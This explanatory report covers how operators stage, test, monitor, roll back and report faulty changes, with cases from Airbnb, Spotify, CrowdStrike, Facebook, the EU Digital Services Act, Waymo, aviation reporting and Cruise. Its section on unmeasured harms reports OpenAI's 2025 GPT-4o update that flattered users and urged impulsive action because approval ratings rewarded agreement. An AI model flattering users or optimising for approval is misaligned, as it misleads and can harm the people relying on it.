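In *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues describe software that adds users to an experiment in stages during its first 24 hours. The software automatically stops the experiment if any metric falls by more than 20% with an adjusted p-value of 0.01 or less.

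A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the change had no effect. The adjustment reduces the false alarms that occur by chance when software makes many checks.

The rule needs both conditions because bookings could fall by half among 20 users by chance, while a 2% fall among millions of users is probably real but not an emergency. A real fall of 15% would not trigger the automatic stop, so people still have to study the fuller results that come later. Airbnb has used the system for more than 85% of new experiments since making it the default, and Lin and colleagues credit it with helping to prevent dozens of incidents.

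Deciding whether to ship a change needs a stricter rule, because most bad changes are not emergencies. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* recommends shipping a change only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- At least one success metric, which the change is meant to improve, is significantly better.
- For every guardrail metric, there is significant evidence that any loss is smaller than a margin chosen beforehand.
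- No metric shows significant evidence of getting worse.
- No quality check suggests a fault in the experiment, such as groups of the wrong size.

Spotify's guardrail condition requires positive evidence that any harm is small, so a change fails if the test is uninformative. If engineers required only that a test find no harm, they could pass almost any change by running a test too small to detect harm.

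This makes it harder for good changes to pass. If each guardrail test has an 80% chance of clearing a harmless change, and the tests are independent, the chance that five all clear it is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With ten guardrails it is 11%. Spotify compensates by making each test more sensitive, which requires more users. With five guardrails and one success metric, giving each test a 96.7% chance of success keeps the overall chance at 80% or more. Teams that cannot find the extra users have an incentive to use fewer guardrails.

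### An update that skipped the stages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. About 8.5 million of them crashed, disrupting hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*.

CrowdStrike released its main software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it also sent out frequent small files listing new kinds of attack for the software to look for. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released the July files based on an earlier stress test, the checks of an automatic validator and the success of several previous files.

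The fault had been there since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it to a mismatch between the files, which could refer to 21 inputs, and the software, which supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never tried to read it. One of the July files required a particular value, so the software tried to read it from memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed. The validator had missed the problem because it, too, was written for 21 inputs.

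CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that did not repair computers that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of its Windows installations were back online. Rollback is a good safeguard only if engineers can still deliver the previous version to users and doing so undoes the damage.

A staged rollout would almost certainly have caught this fault, because computers crashed soon after receiving the file. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Security companies have a reason to hurry, since customers are exposed to new attacks until an update arrives, but even a short pause would have revealed this fault. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files to a small test group first and then to successive groups of machines, with a waiting period after each step.

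### Harms that nobody measures

Staged release catches crashes well because companies count them and nobody wants them. It is much less reliable when a harmful change also makes users happier or more active in the short term. Airbnb's automatic stop, for example, triggers when metrics fall, so it would not react to a harm that raised engagement.

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released it. The update had done well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and gave more weight to the favourable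 results.

The A/B tests were a poor check on the update because they relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also used as a new training signal. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a model that learned to flatter would look better in the test. Adding more users would only have made the misleading result more precise.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem from early use and user feedback. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the company had held the release at 5% or 10% of them for a few days, it would probably have received the same complaints with far fewer people using the new version. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and committed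 to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good.

Outside researchers found a similar gap on Twitter (now X) between what people use and what they want. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets in random order.

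The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate difference) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Participants liked the algorithm's choices very slightly better overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the algorithm succeeded in getting people to spend more time on the platform.

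Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the collected tweets by what participants said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but mainly by removing tweets from the other political side. Replacing an engagement metric with a satisfaction metric can therefore create a new problem that needs its own guardrail. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and they rated tweets one by one instead of scrolling past them, so the exact figures may not apply to everyone.

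### Effects slower than the test

Most A/B tests run for no more than a few weeks, but some harms and benefits take months to appear. Xia and colleagues give the example of a company that shows more advertisements and gains revenue at once, but later loses irritated users. OpenAI made a related mistake with GPT-4o. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes OpenAI's admission that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

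A long-term holdout, a group of users kept on the original version throughout, helps the company detect slow effects and small losses that add up over many updates. Such losses are as much a danger for feeds as for medical devices with pre-approved changes. The company can see the whole loss by comparing the holdout with everyone else.

But the holdout does not show which update caused the loss, and its users miss any real improvements and safety fixes. Users can also switch groups by accident. Microsoft warns that a website that identifies people by cookies may put them in the other group after they clear their cookies, so cookies suit only short tests.

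Some of the long-term effects people fear may not exist. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that changed users' feeds for up to three months and found no significant effect on users' hostility towards political opponents. This is good evidence against a large, direct effect within that time. The experiments could not show what would happen if the platform changed the feed for everyone, because people would then have a reason to change what they post.

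### Effects that spread between users

An A/B test assumes that one person's version does not affect anybody else. On a social platform this is often false. If the new version makes people share more rumours, their friends in the control group read those rumours too. This makes the two groups more alike, so the change looks safer than it is.

The groups can also affect each other through the software. Microsoft describes tests in which the old and new versions share part of a machine-learning model or its training data. The model then learns from users of the new version, which changes what users of the old version see. Engineers can prevent this by separating the models. To limit the spread between friends, they can assign everyone in a cluster of connected users to the same version. But people in a cluster tend to behave alike, so a test with 10 million users in 1,000 clusters may be little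 more informative than a test with a few thousand unconnected people.

Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its News Feed shows how far such effects can reach. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describe it from internal documents. Facebook wanted to encourage "meaningful social interactions" and also to reverse a decline in comments and posts. It scored interactions with points:

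| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The change worked by these measures. In tests that August, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Facebook's researchers also found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it attracted comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative.

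An A/B test before the launch could not have measured this. A party has little reason to rewrite its posts for a change that affects 1% of readers. Once the change reaches everyone, the party writes angrier posts, and people in any remaining control group see them too.

The evidence that the algorithm caused the shift comes mainly from what publishers and political parties told Facebook, and they had an interest in blaming the algorithm. A Facebook spokesman replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. That fairly answers the claim that Facebook created these divisions, but not the complaint that its feed rewarded people for making them worse.

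Facebook's staff proposed several remedies, including no longer promoting posts that the algorithm predicted would spread through long chains of reshares. In early tests on political and health information, this reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook adopted it for those subjects in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely, but not to launching it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interaction score. In effect, the score had become a guardrail that the safety fix could not materially worsen. Facebook's researchers had found the harm, but the rule for deciding what to launch gave that harm too little weight.

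### What the Digital Services Act adds

The European Union's Digital Services Act addresses this problem by making the largest platforms look for harms that their own metrics may leave out. It applies its strictest duties to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Three of them bear directly on recommenders:

- Every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks, the company must assess the serious risks that its service creates, including those from its recommender. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce them.
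- Every year an independent auditor, whom the company pays, must check whether it has met its obligations.
- The company must give researchers access to public data. Researchers whom a national regulator has approved can also request internal data to study these risks.

Platforms must also explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and the largest must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user.

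Researcher access could be especially valuable. Milli and colleagues had to collect tweets from 806 volunteers through a browser extension, whereas a researcher with internal data could study rare harms among millions of people. But access has caused conflict. Eunews (2026) reports that in October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces these duties on the largest platforms, issued preliminary findings on TikTok's handling of researchers' access to public data.

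In 2026 the European Commission turned to the design of the feeds themselves. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender could harm users (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The law firm Schjødt reads the decision as a demand to redesign these features instead of offering users optional controls (*Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026).

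In July the Commission issued similar findings against Facebook and Instagram, with personalised recommendations among the features at issue (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026). Later that month the Commission objected that TikTok could recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds with public accounts to any other user (European Commission, *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026).

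The finding most relevant to recommenders came in November. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the more a person watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image, the more of them the feed recommends. An A/B test could easily miss this harm because it may affect only a small group of vulnerable people, it builds up through repetition, and those people may watch more as it gets worse. TikTok rejected these findings too, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

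All these findings were preliminary. The companies can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The November findings also concern whether TikTok assessed and reduced the risk adequately. This is easier to establish than how many people the feed harmed, but it gives platforms no measured limit to build into their tests.

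In December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that the risk stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual assessments, even though the company had identified it. If that is right, neither the assessments nor the required audits led Meta to fix a known problem.

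The Commission had opened its investigation of Meta in April 2024, more than two and a half years earlier. An operator that replaces its ranking model every week would have released over 130 versions in that time. Enforcement at this pace can change which risks a company takes seriously, but it cannot protect people from a particular bad update. That protection depends on the company's own tests and on whether it has chosen to measure the harm.

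## Monitor the system in use and restrict it when it fails

Some faults get past every test and every stage of a rollout because the situation that triggers them is rare or the harm builds up slowly. The operator then has to notice these faults in ordinary use and limit the damage while engineers fix them.

### How the monitoring loop works

A working loop has five steps:

1. The operator collects signals of trouble, such as crashes, near misses, traffic citations, complaints and unusual behaviour in the vehicles' logs.
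2. It decides in advance which signals require action. For common events this is usually a count, such as 17 injury crashes in four weeks. For a dangerous and unmistakable error, one event may be enough.
3. A named person or committee has the authority to restrict the system at once, before anyone knows the cause.
4. Engineers find the cause, correct it and test the correction.
5. The operator checks in real use that the problem has gone, and only then lifts the restriction.

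The loop can run at very different speeds. Run-time assurance on an aircraft completes the first three steps in a fraction of a second, and Airbnb's software can stop a bad experiment within hours. A robotaxi company often needs days or weeks, because people have to watch recordings and judge whether the car did something wrong.

At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee can restrict where the cars drive and order urgent software changes. The Safety Board, which approves releases, decides whether to issue a recall. Outside the company, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, investigates defects and oversees recalls, and California's DMV can change Waymo's permit.

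### Rollback, restriction, recall and suspension

An operator that finds a fault has four main options, and it can combine them:

| Measure | What happens | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The vehicles return to an earlier version | A recent update introduced the fault | It cannot remove a fault that earlier versions share |
| Narrower operating domain | The vehicles avoid the conditions in which they fail | The operator can tell in advance where those conditions will occur | The vehicles may meet them anyway |
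| Recall | The maker formally declares a safety defect and commits to a remedy | The public and the regulator need a record they can follow up | It does not stop the vehicles or show that the remedy works |
| Full suspension | No vehicle operates | Nobody knows the cause or where the fault will appear next | It also stops all the safe journeys |

Full suspension can do more harm than it seems to. Suppose a fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter stops for a week, and people drive the 3.8 million miles it would have driven. At the injury rates Waymo publishes for its own cars and for human drivers, the switch would cause about 12 extra injury crashes. Suspension is still right if the fault could do more harm than that, but a narrower restriction is better when engineers know where the danger is.

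Recalls were developed for parts that a mechanic has to replace. Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, so it has no customers to notify and nobody has to visit a garage. The recall may come after the repair. *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reports that Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025 because they could hit gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers only software released before 7 November 2024, when Waymo released the update, so the recall came six months after it.

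A software recall is still useful because it puts the fault on the public record. The company has to describe the defect and the remedy, and then send NHTSA eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones. Outsiders can compare these filings with what the cars do next. Waymo's filings are also the best public evidence of how its monitoring loop works, although they give only the company's side.

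### How soon a doubling of crashes would show

If the fleet drives 50 million miles a quarter at Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, it will have about 34 injury crashes a quarter, or 2.6 a week. A faulty update that doubled the rate would raise this to 5.2 a week.

One bad week is weak evidence of a higher crash rate, since a fleet with the normal rate would have five or more injury crashes in about one week in eight. Four weeks of data give a clearer comparison, because the operator would expect 10.3 crashes at the normal rate and 20.6 at the doubled rate. It might therefore set the alarm at 17 crashes in four weeks. If crashes occur independently, this alarm would detect a doubling in that time 82% of the time. At the normal rate, it would go off falsely in about 3% of four-week periods, or roughly once every two years.

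By then, the update would have caused about ten extra injury crashes. The operator could set the alarm at 14 crashes instead, which would catch a doubling 95% of the time but cause about two false alarms a year. Using both thresholds makes sense, with 14 crashes leading to a review and 17 to a restriction, because an unnecessary review does little harm.

If only 5% of the fleet has the new version, the same test would take 20 times longer, or 80 weeks, because these cars would normally have only one injury crash every eight weeks. As with the pooled miles, the change would be hard to see in figures for the whole fleet, which would rise only from 10.3 to 10.8 injury crashes in four weeks. A small first stage can still detect a very large increase in crashes. If the update made injury crashes ten times as frequent, the operator would have an 89% chance of seeing at least three in the first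 four weeks, compared with less than 2% if the update had not changed the crash rate.

For rarer harms, even the whole fleet is too small:

| Harm to detect, if its rate doubles | Normal number | Time for the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes, whole fleet | 2.6 a week | 4 weeks |
| Injury crashes, 5% of the fleet | 1 every 8 weeks | 80 weeks |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death, whole fleet | 2 a year | About 5 years |
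| Deaths, whole fleet, at the US human rate of 2013 | 2.2 a year | Nearly 5 years |
| Deaths, whole fleet, at a fifth of that rate | 0.4 a year | About 24 years |

The safer the cars are, the longer a doubling of deaths takes to show.

Even these times are optimistic, because they assume nothing else changes. Waymo has 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin and 0.86 in Los Angeles, so its overall rate could rise just because it drove a larger share of its miles in Los Angeles. Comparing each city with its own past would avoid that mistake, but would leave fewer crashes in each comparison.

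An operator therefore has to watch for dangerous behaviour that usually ends without a crash. In three recent Waymo cases, such behaviour revealed a fault that probably would not have shown up in the crash rate.

### School buses in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove on while its signals were still active.

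NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, made one of these older features dangerous by changing how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and moved the car to clear the way.

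| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A car slows to 5 mph for a bus and then passes it. Waymo's monitoring finds the event, which the company later identifies as the first known case. |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause. |
| 30 October | The Field Safety Committee orders an urgent software change. |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs it on all affected cars in stages. |
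| 2 December | The Safety Board decides to recall 3,067 vehicles. |

Waymo's monitoring worked, but the repair took eight weeks from the first known event. A television station in Atlanta also broadcast a video of a Waymo car passing a school bus in September. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) explains that the agency opened its investigation in October because of a media report of one such incident. The car had come out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it.

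In Austin, the evidence came from school buses, whose cameras photograph any vehicle that passes an extended stop arm. The school district therefore had a count that did not depend on Waymo, and an outside count is a valuable check on a company's own. According to Wessling, the district recorded 19 passings by Waymo cars in the first months of the school year, including one just after a student had crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Waymo linked 12 citations to the software fault. The two figures measure different things, so the gap does not show that Waymo missed seven cases.

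#### The violations continue

The district told NHTSA that five of the passings took place in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software to correct the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools while buses were loading and unloading. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo refused because it believed the updates were sufficient and that its cars now did better than human drivers.

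The five November cases are inconclusive because Waymo was still installing the update until the 17th, so some of the cars may have had the old software. Later cases are harder to explain that way. By January 2026 the district had counted about two dozen passings (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). Another followed on 25 March (Audacy, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). Philip Koopman, the critic of phased expansion, concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully solve the problem.

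The best-documented case is from 12 January. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends improvements. An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

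Here the software had stopped the car correctly, but the person acting as its fallback gave it bad information. The November update made the car less likely to move off on its own, but it could not prevent this kind of human error. Engineers had corrected one cause of the violations, but they needed to reduce the total number.

A wrong answer from one remote worker should not have been enough to move the car. Waymo could require the car to stay put while its own sensors detect flashing lights or an extended stop arm, whatever the remote worker says. The car would occasionally wait without reason, but that usually matters little when children may be crossing. A US Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how self-driving companies use remote assistance, according to the trade publication School Bus Fleet.

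#### Better than human drivers?

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, pointed out that none of the incidents had involved a collision, and said he was confident that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. That may be true. Five other vehicles also passed the bus on 12 January, four of them before the Waymo car.

But to settle the comparison, we need to know how many times Waymo cars met a stopped bus, as well as how many violations there were. Two dozen violations in 1,000 encounters would be a serious failure rate, while two dozen in 100,000 would be about one in 4,000. In December, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters. It also asked how the company learned of each incident, what could lead it to ground its fleet, and when a remote assistant could let a car pass a bus.

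Even if Waymo's cars compared favourably with human drivers, that would be a weak reason to refuse the district's request. The restriction would have covered only certain hours and places, and Waymo could have lifted it once the buses' cameras showed that the violations had stopped. A fleet operator can restrict its cars within hours, which nobody can do for all the human drivers who pass school buses.

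### Flooded roads

Waymo responded much faster to a flood. On 20 April 2026 an empty car came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and drove on.

The sensors had provided the right warning, but the software responded to it badly. Waymo narrowed the operating domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Four days later, the Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. A rollback could not have helped, because the recall covered software going back to March 2022.

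This is close to how the loop should work. Waymo restricted the cars after just one event, which gave engineers time to develop a permanent fix without leaving the whole fleet exposed.

The operating limit is the weak point. Before 20 April, it allowed the cars onto roads where they might meet water they could not handle safely. The new limit is tighter, but it depends on predicting where floods will occur. If a drain blocks on a road that Waymo considers low-risk, a car may still meet deep water with software that slows the car when it should stop.

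For this reason, a restriction is a poor substitute for a repair. Waymo was still developing a repair in May. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a reply to the recall, called the limits an interim remedy and required Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. It is unclear whether Waymo has since finished that remedy.

### Closed freeway lanes

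Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. By the following spring, its cars were driving into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the company's account of 13 such entries.

The first six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, when the cars drove past signs closing the ramps. The Field Safety Committee began to review them on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it tracked and responded to planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day.

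Waymo said its cars entered the construction zones because the software sometimes failed to recognise them and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The company decided on a recall on 8 June and began installing new software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered one. The company began returning to freeways on 25 June.

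Waymo stressed that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and had notified regulators itself, in a statement reported by Quartz (2026). The record supports this, and the company acted within a day of the May incidents, but the fix did not last.

#### California steps in

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars had eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 9 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another drove onto the shoulder of Interstate 280 to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

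On 11 November, California's DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV said the cars had kept entering construction zones despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the incidents of 18 May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).

Waymo then paused freeway driving in the rest of the country to evaluate its performance, but continued rides on ordinary streets. The service had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

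Waymo also filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for a problem with closed freeway lanes that had no permanent fix as of 30 November. The other was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had already corrected.

#### Two views of the same incidents

Waymo responded to the ban by saying that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions (ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026)). This is important, but eleven incidents are too few to show that driving into a closed lane is safe. Even if each incident had a 20% chance of causing a collision, there would be about a 9% chance of no collisions in all eleven. Waymo's low injury rate does not show this either, because the company's comparison with human drivers covers only ordinary streets.

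The DMV's stronger argument is that the problem came back. After Waymo had found causes, changed the software and returned to freeways, its cars again drove where people were working. This is good evidence that the June fix was incomplete, but the fix may still have helped. Waymo reported 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Outsiders cannot tell whether the rate fell without knowing how many closures the cars passed in each period.

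The timing also suggests that Waymo's threshold for action was too high. Waymo changed its operating limits the same day one car drove into a flood, but its cars were still using freeways after eight closed-lane incidents in just over five weeks, and three more entered a closure on 9 November. Waymo should have restricted the cars again, at least near construction, after one clear repeat following a supposed fix.

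Incidents like these also tend to come in groups, with five cars in one day, then seven, then three. All the cars run much the same software, so a closure that confuses one is likely to confuse the next. This violates the assumption of independence behind the four-week crash test, and it lets a fleet do a lot of damage before a committee meets. An operator could reduce that risk by automatically closing a stretch of road to the whole fleet as soon as one car wrongly enters it.

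#### What it would take to return

Waymo must show the California DMV that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before it can use the state's freeways again. The company plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

This could take a lot of testing. Suppose Waymo wants to show with 95% confidence that its new software wrongly enters fewer than one in 10,000 closures. (The numbers here are invented.) By the 3/n rule, the cars would have to encounter about 30,000 closures without a wrong entry. A full fleet that encountered 1,000 a day could do this in a month, while a few test cars that encountered 50 a day would need 600 days. Driving past the same closure repeatedly would count for less, because the closures need to differ.

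The test cars alone are therefore unlikely to provide enough evidence soon. Waymo could add simulations and closed-track trials, then return a few cars to freeways, away from known construction at first. It would still need to agree with the DMV in advance on how many closures the cars must handle safely before more cars may return, and on what happens if a car drives into a closed lane.

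## Report incidents and learn from them

A company that monitors its fleet can correct its own faults, but regulators and other companies learn about those faults only if somebody reports them. The people who know most about a mistake often have the most to lose by reporting it. Aviation and road transport collect this information through confidential reports from individuals, independent investigations, and crash reports that companies must file by law.

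### Confidential reports of near misses

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a hill. United warned only its own pilots. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach, and their plane hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in May 1975, but pilots had reason to be wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to receive the reports instead. The FAA still pays for the programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it handles a report:

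1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes an unsafe event or a hazard. Nobody need have been hurt.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days and group it with any others about the same event.
3. If the hazard needs attention, they send a warning, without names, to an organisation that can correct it.
4. They select some reports for closer study and may telephone the reporter to ask for details.
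5. They remove everything that could identify the reporter, add the result to a public database and destroy the original.

The reporter gets back the part of the form with their name on it, as proof of filing. This proof is valuable because the FAA will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence for the violation they reported, provided that:

- the violation was not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
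- the FAA has not found the reporter in violation during the previous five years
- the reporter filed within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it

The words "should have known" mean that a pilot cannot get more time to report a mistake by failing to look for it. The immunity is also limited, since the FAA may still record the violation.

In 2023, for example, ASRS warned the FAA that pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA arranged to correct the charts. By the end of that year, ASRS had received about 2.07 million reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or one for every 278 reports. ASRS cannot order anyone to act on an alert, and its analysts do not normally check whether a report is true.

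### Independent investigation and compulsory reports

Aircraft operators must notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. NTSB investigators collect evidence themselves and can compel others to hand it over. Companies involved may supply technical staff to help, but not lawyers or insurers. The NTSB then publishes the evidence, the probable cause and its recommendations. It cannot fine anyone or change a rule, and US law bars the use of its conclusions in lawsuits for damages. Since it is separate from the FAA, it can also blame the FAA.

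The NTSB can investigate incidents that don't involve a crash. It is investigating the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026 without hitting anyone, and Waymo and the school district are both parties to the investigation. It published its preliminary account seven weeks after the event and intends to recommend ways to prevent similar ones.

Makers and operators of automated cars must also report crashes to NHTSA. Its Standing General Order of 2021 applies if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The order originally gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 extended this to five days and ended the requirement to report minor crashes that cause less than $1,000 of damage.

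The three systems collect different information:

| | ASRS | NTSB | Standing General Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Any unsafe event or hazard that someone chooses to report | An accident or a listed serious incident | A crash involving an automated driving system |
| Deadline | 10 days, to qualify for immunity | Immediately | Five days for serious crashes, monthly for others |
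| Who receives it | NASA | The NTSB | NHTSA |
| What protects the reporter | Anonymity and limited immunity | A ban on using the NTSB's conclusions in lawsuits for damages | Nothing, though companies can ask NHTSA to withhold business secrets |
| What the public sees | Anonymous reports | Evidence, probable cause and recommendations | Crash data by company, with some descriptions withheld |

### What near misses add

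When accidents are rare, a system that counts only accidents gives little warning. In an invented example, a confusing chart leads crews to descend too early three times a month, and one early descent in 300 ends in a crash. There would be one crash every 100 months on average, so the chart could easily stay in use for years before anyone noticed the problem. But if crews report one early descent in ten, analysts will receive a report about every three months, and they will have about a 97% chance of receiving one before the first crash.

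After a near miss, the crew can also explain what they misunderstood. Their explanation is often more useful than the number of reports, because the chart's publishers can learn from it what to change.

Near misses are a good guide only to accidents with the same cause. Engineers would learn little about the risk of a wing failing from a thousand reports of wrong turns on taxiways. Someone also has to notice a near miss before reporting it, which is much harder for an engineer whose software failed without any visible effect than for a pilot who sees a hill ahead.

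### Why a count of reports is not a rate

The number of reports is the product of three things:

reports = exposure × rate of events × share of events that people report

A change in any of them changes the count. According to NASA, ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%. Airlines cut flights in 2020 because of the pandemic. If flights also fell by 39%, reports per flight did not change, but if flights fell by half, reports per flight rose by 22%. Even if we knew the number of flights, we could not tell whether dangerous events had become more common or crews had become more willing to report them.

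Over the longer term, reports have risen from about 400 a month in the early years to 8,841 a month in 2023, though flying has not become 22 times as dangerous. An increase can even be good news if it means that people trust the reporting system.

NHTSA's crash data have the same weakness. The order does not require companies to report their mileage, so readers cannot turn the counts into crash rates. Readers can compare Waymo's figures with those of human drivers because Waymo chooses to publish its mileage. The 2025 amendment also made earlier and later counts hard to compare, since the total would have fallen even if the cars had kept crashing just as often.

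### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

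Cruise met regulators the next day. By then, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated the incident for Cruise. Cruise's staff played officials a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging, even though a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. California's DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the full video.

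Cruise's early reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order also left out the dragging. The consequences came over the next 14 months:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California's DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits, partly for misrepresenting safety information. The state's utilities commission suspends its driverless taxi service. |
| 26 October 2023 | Cruise stops driverless operations throughout the United States. |
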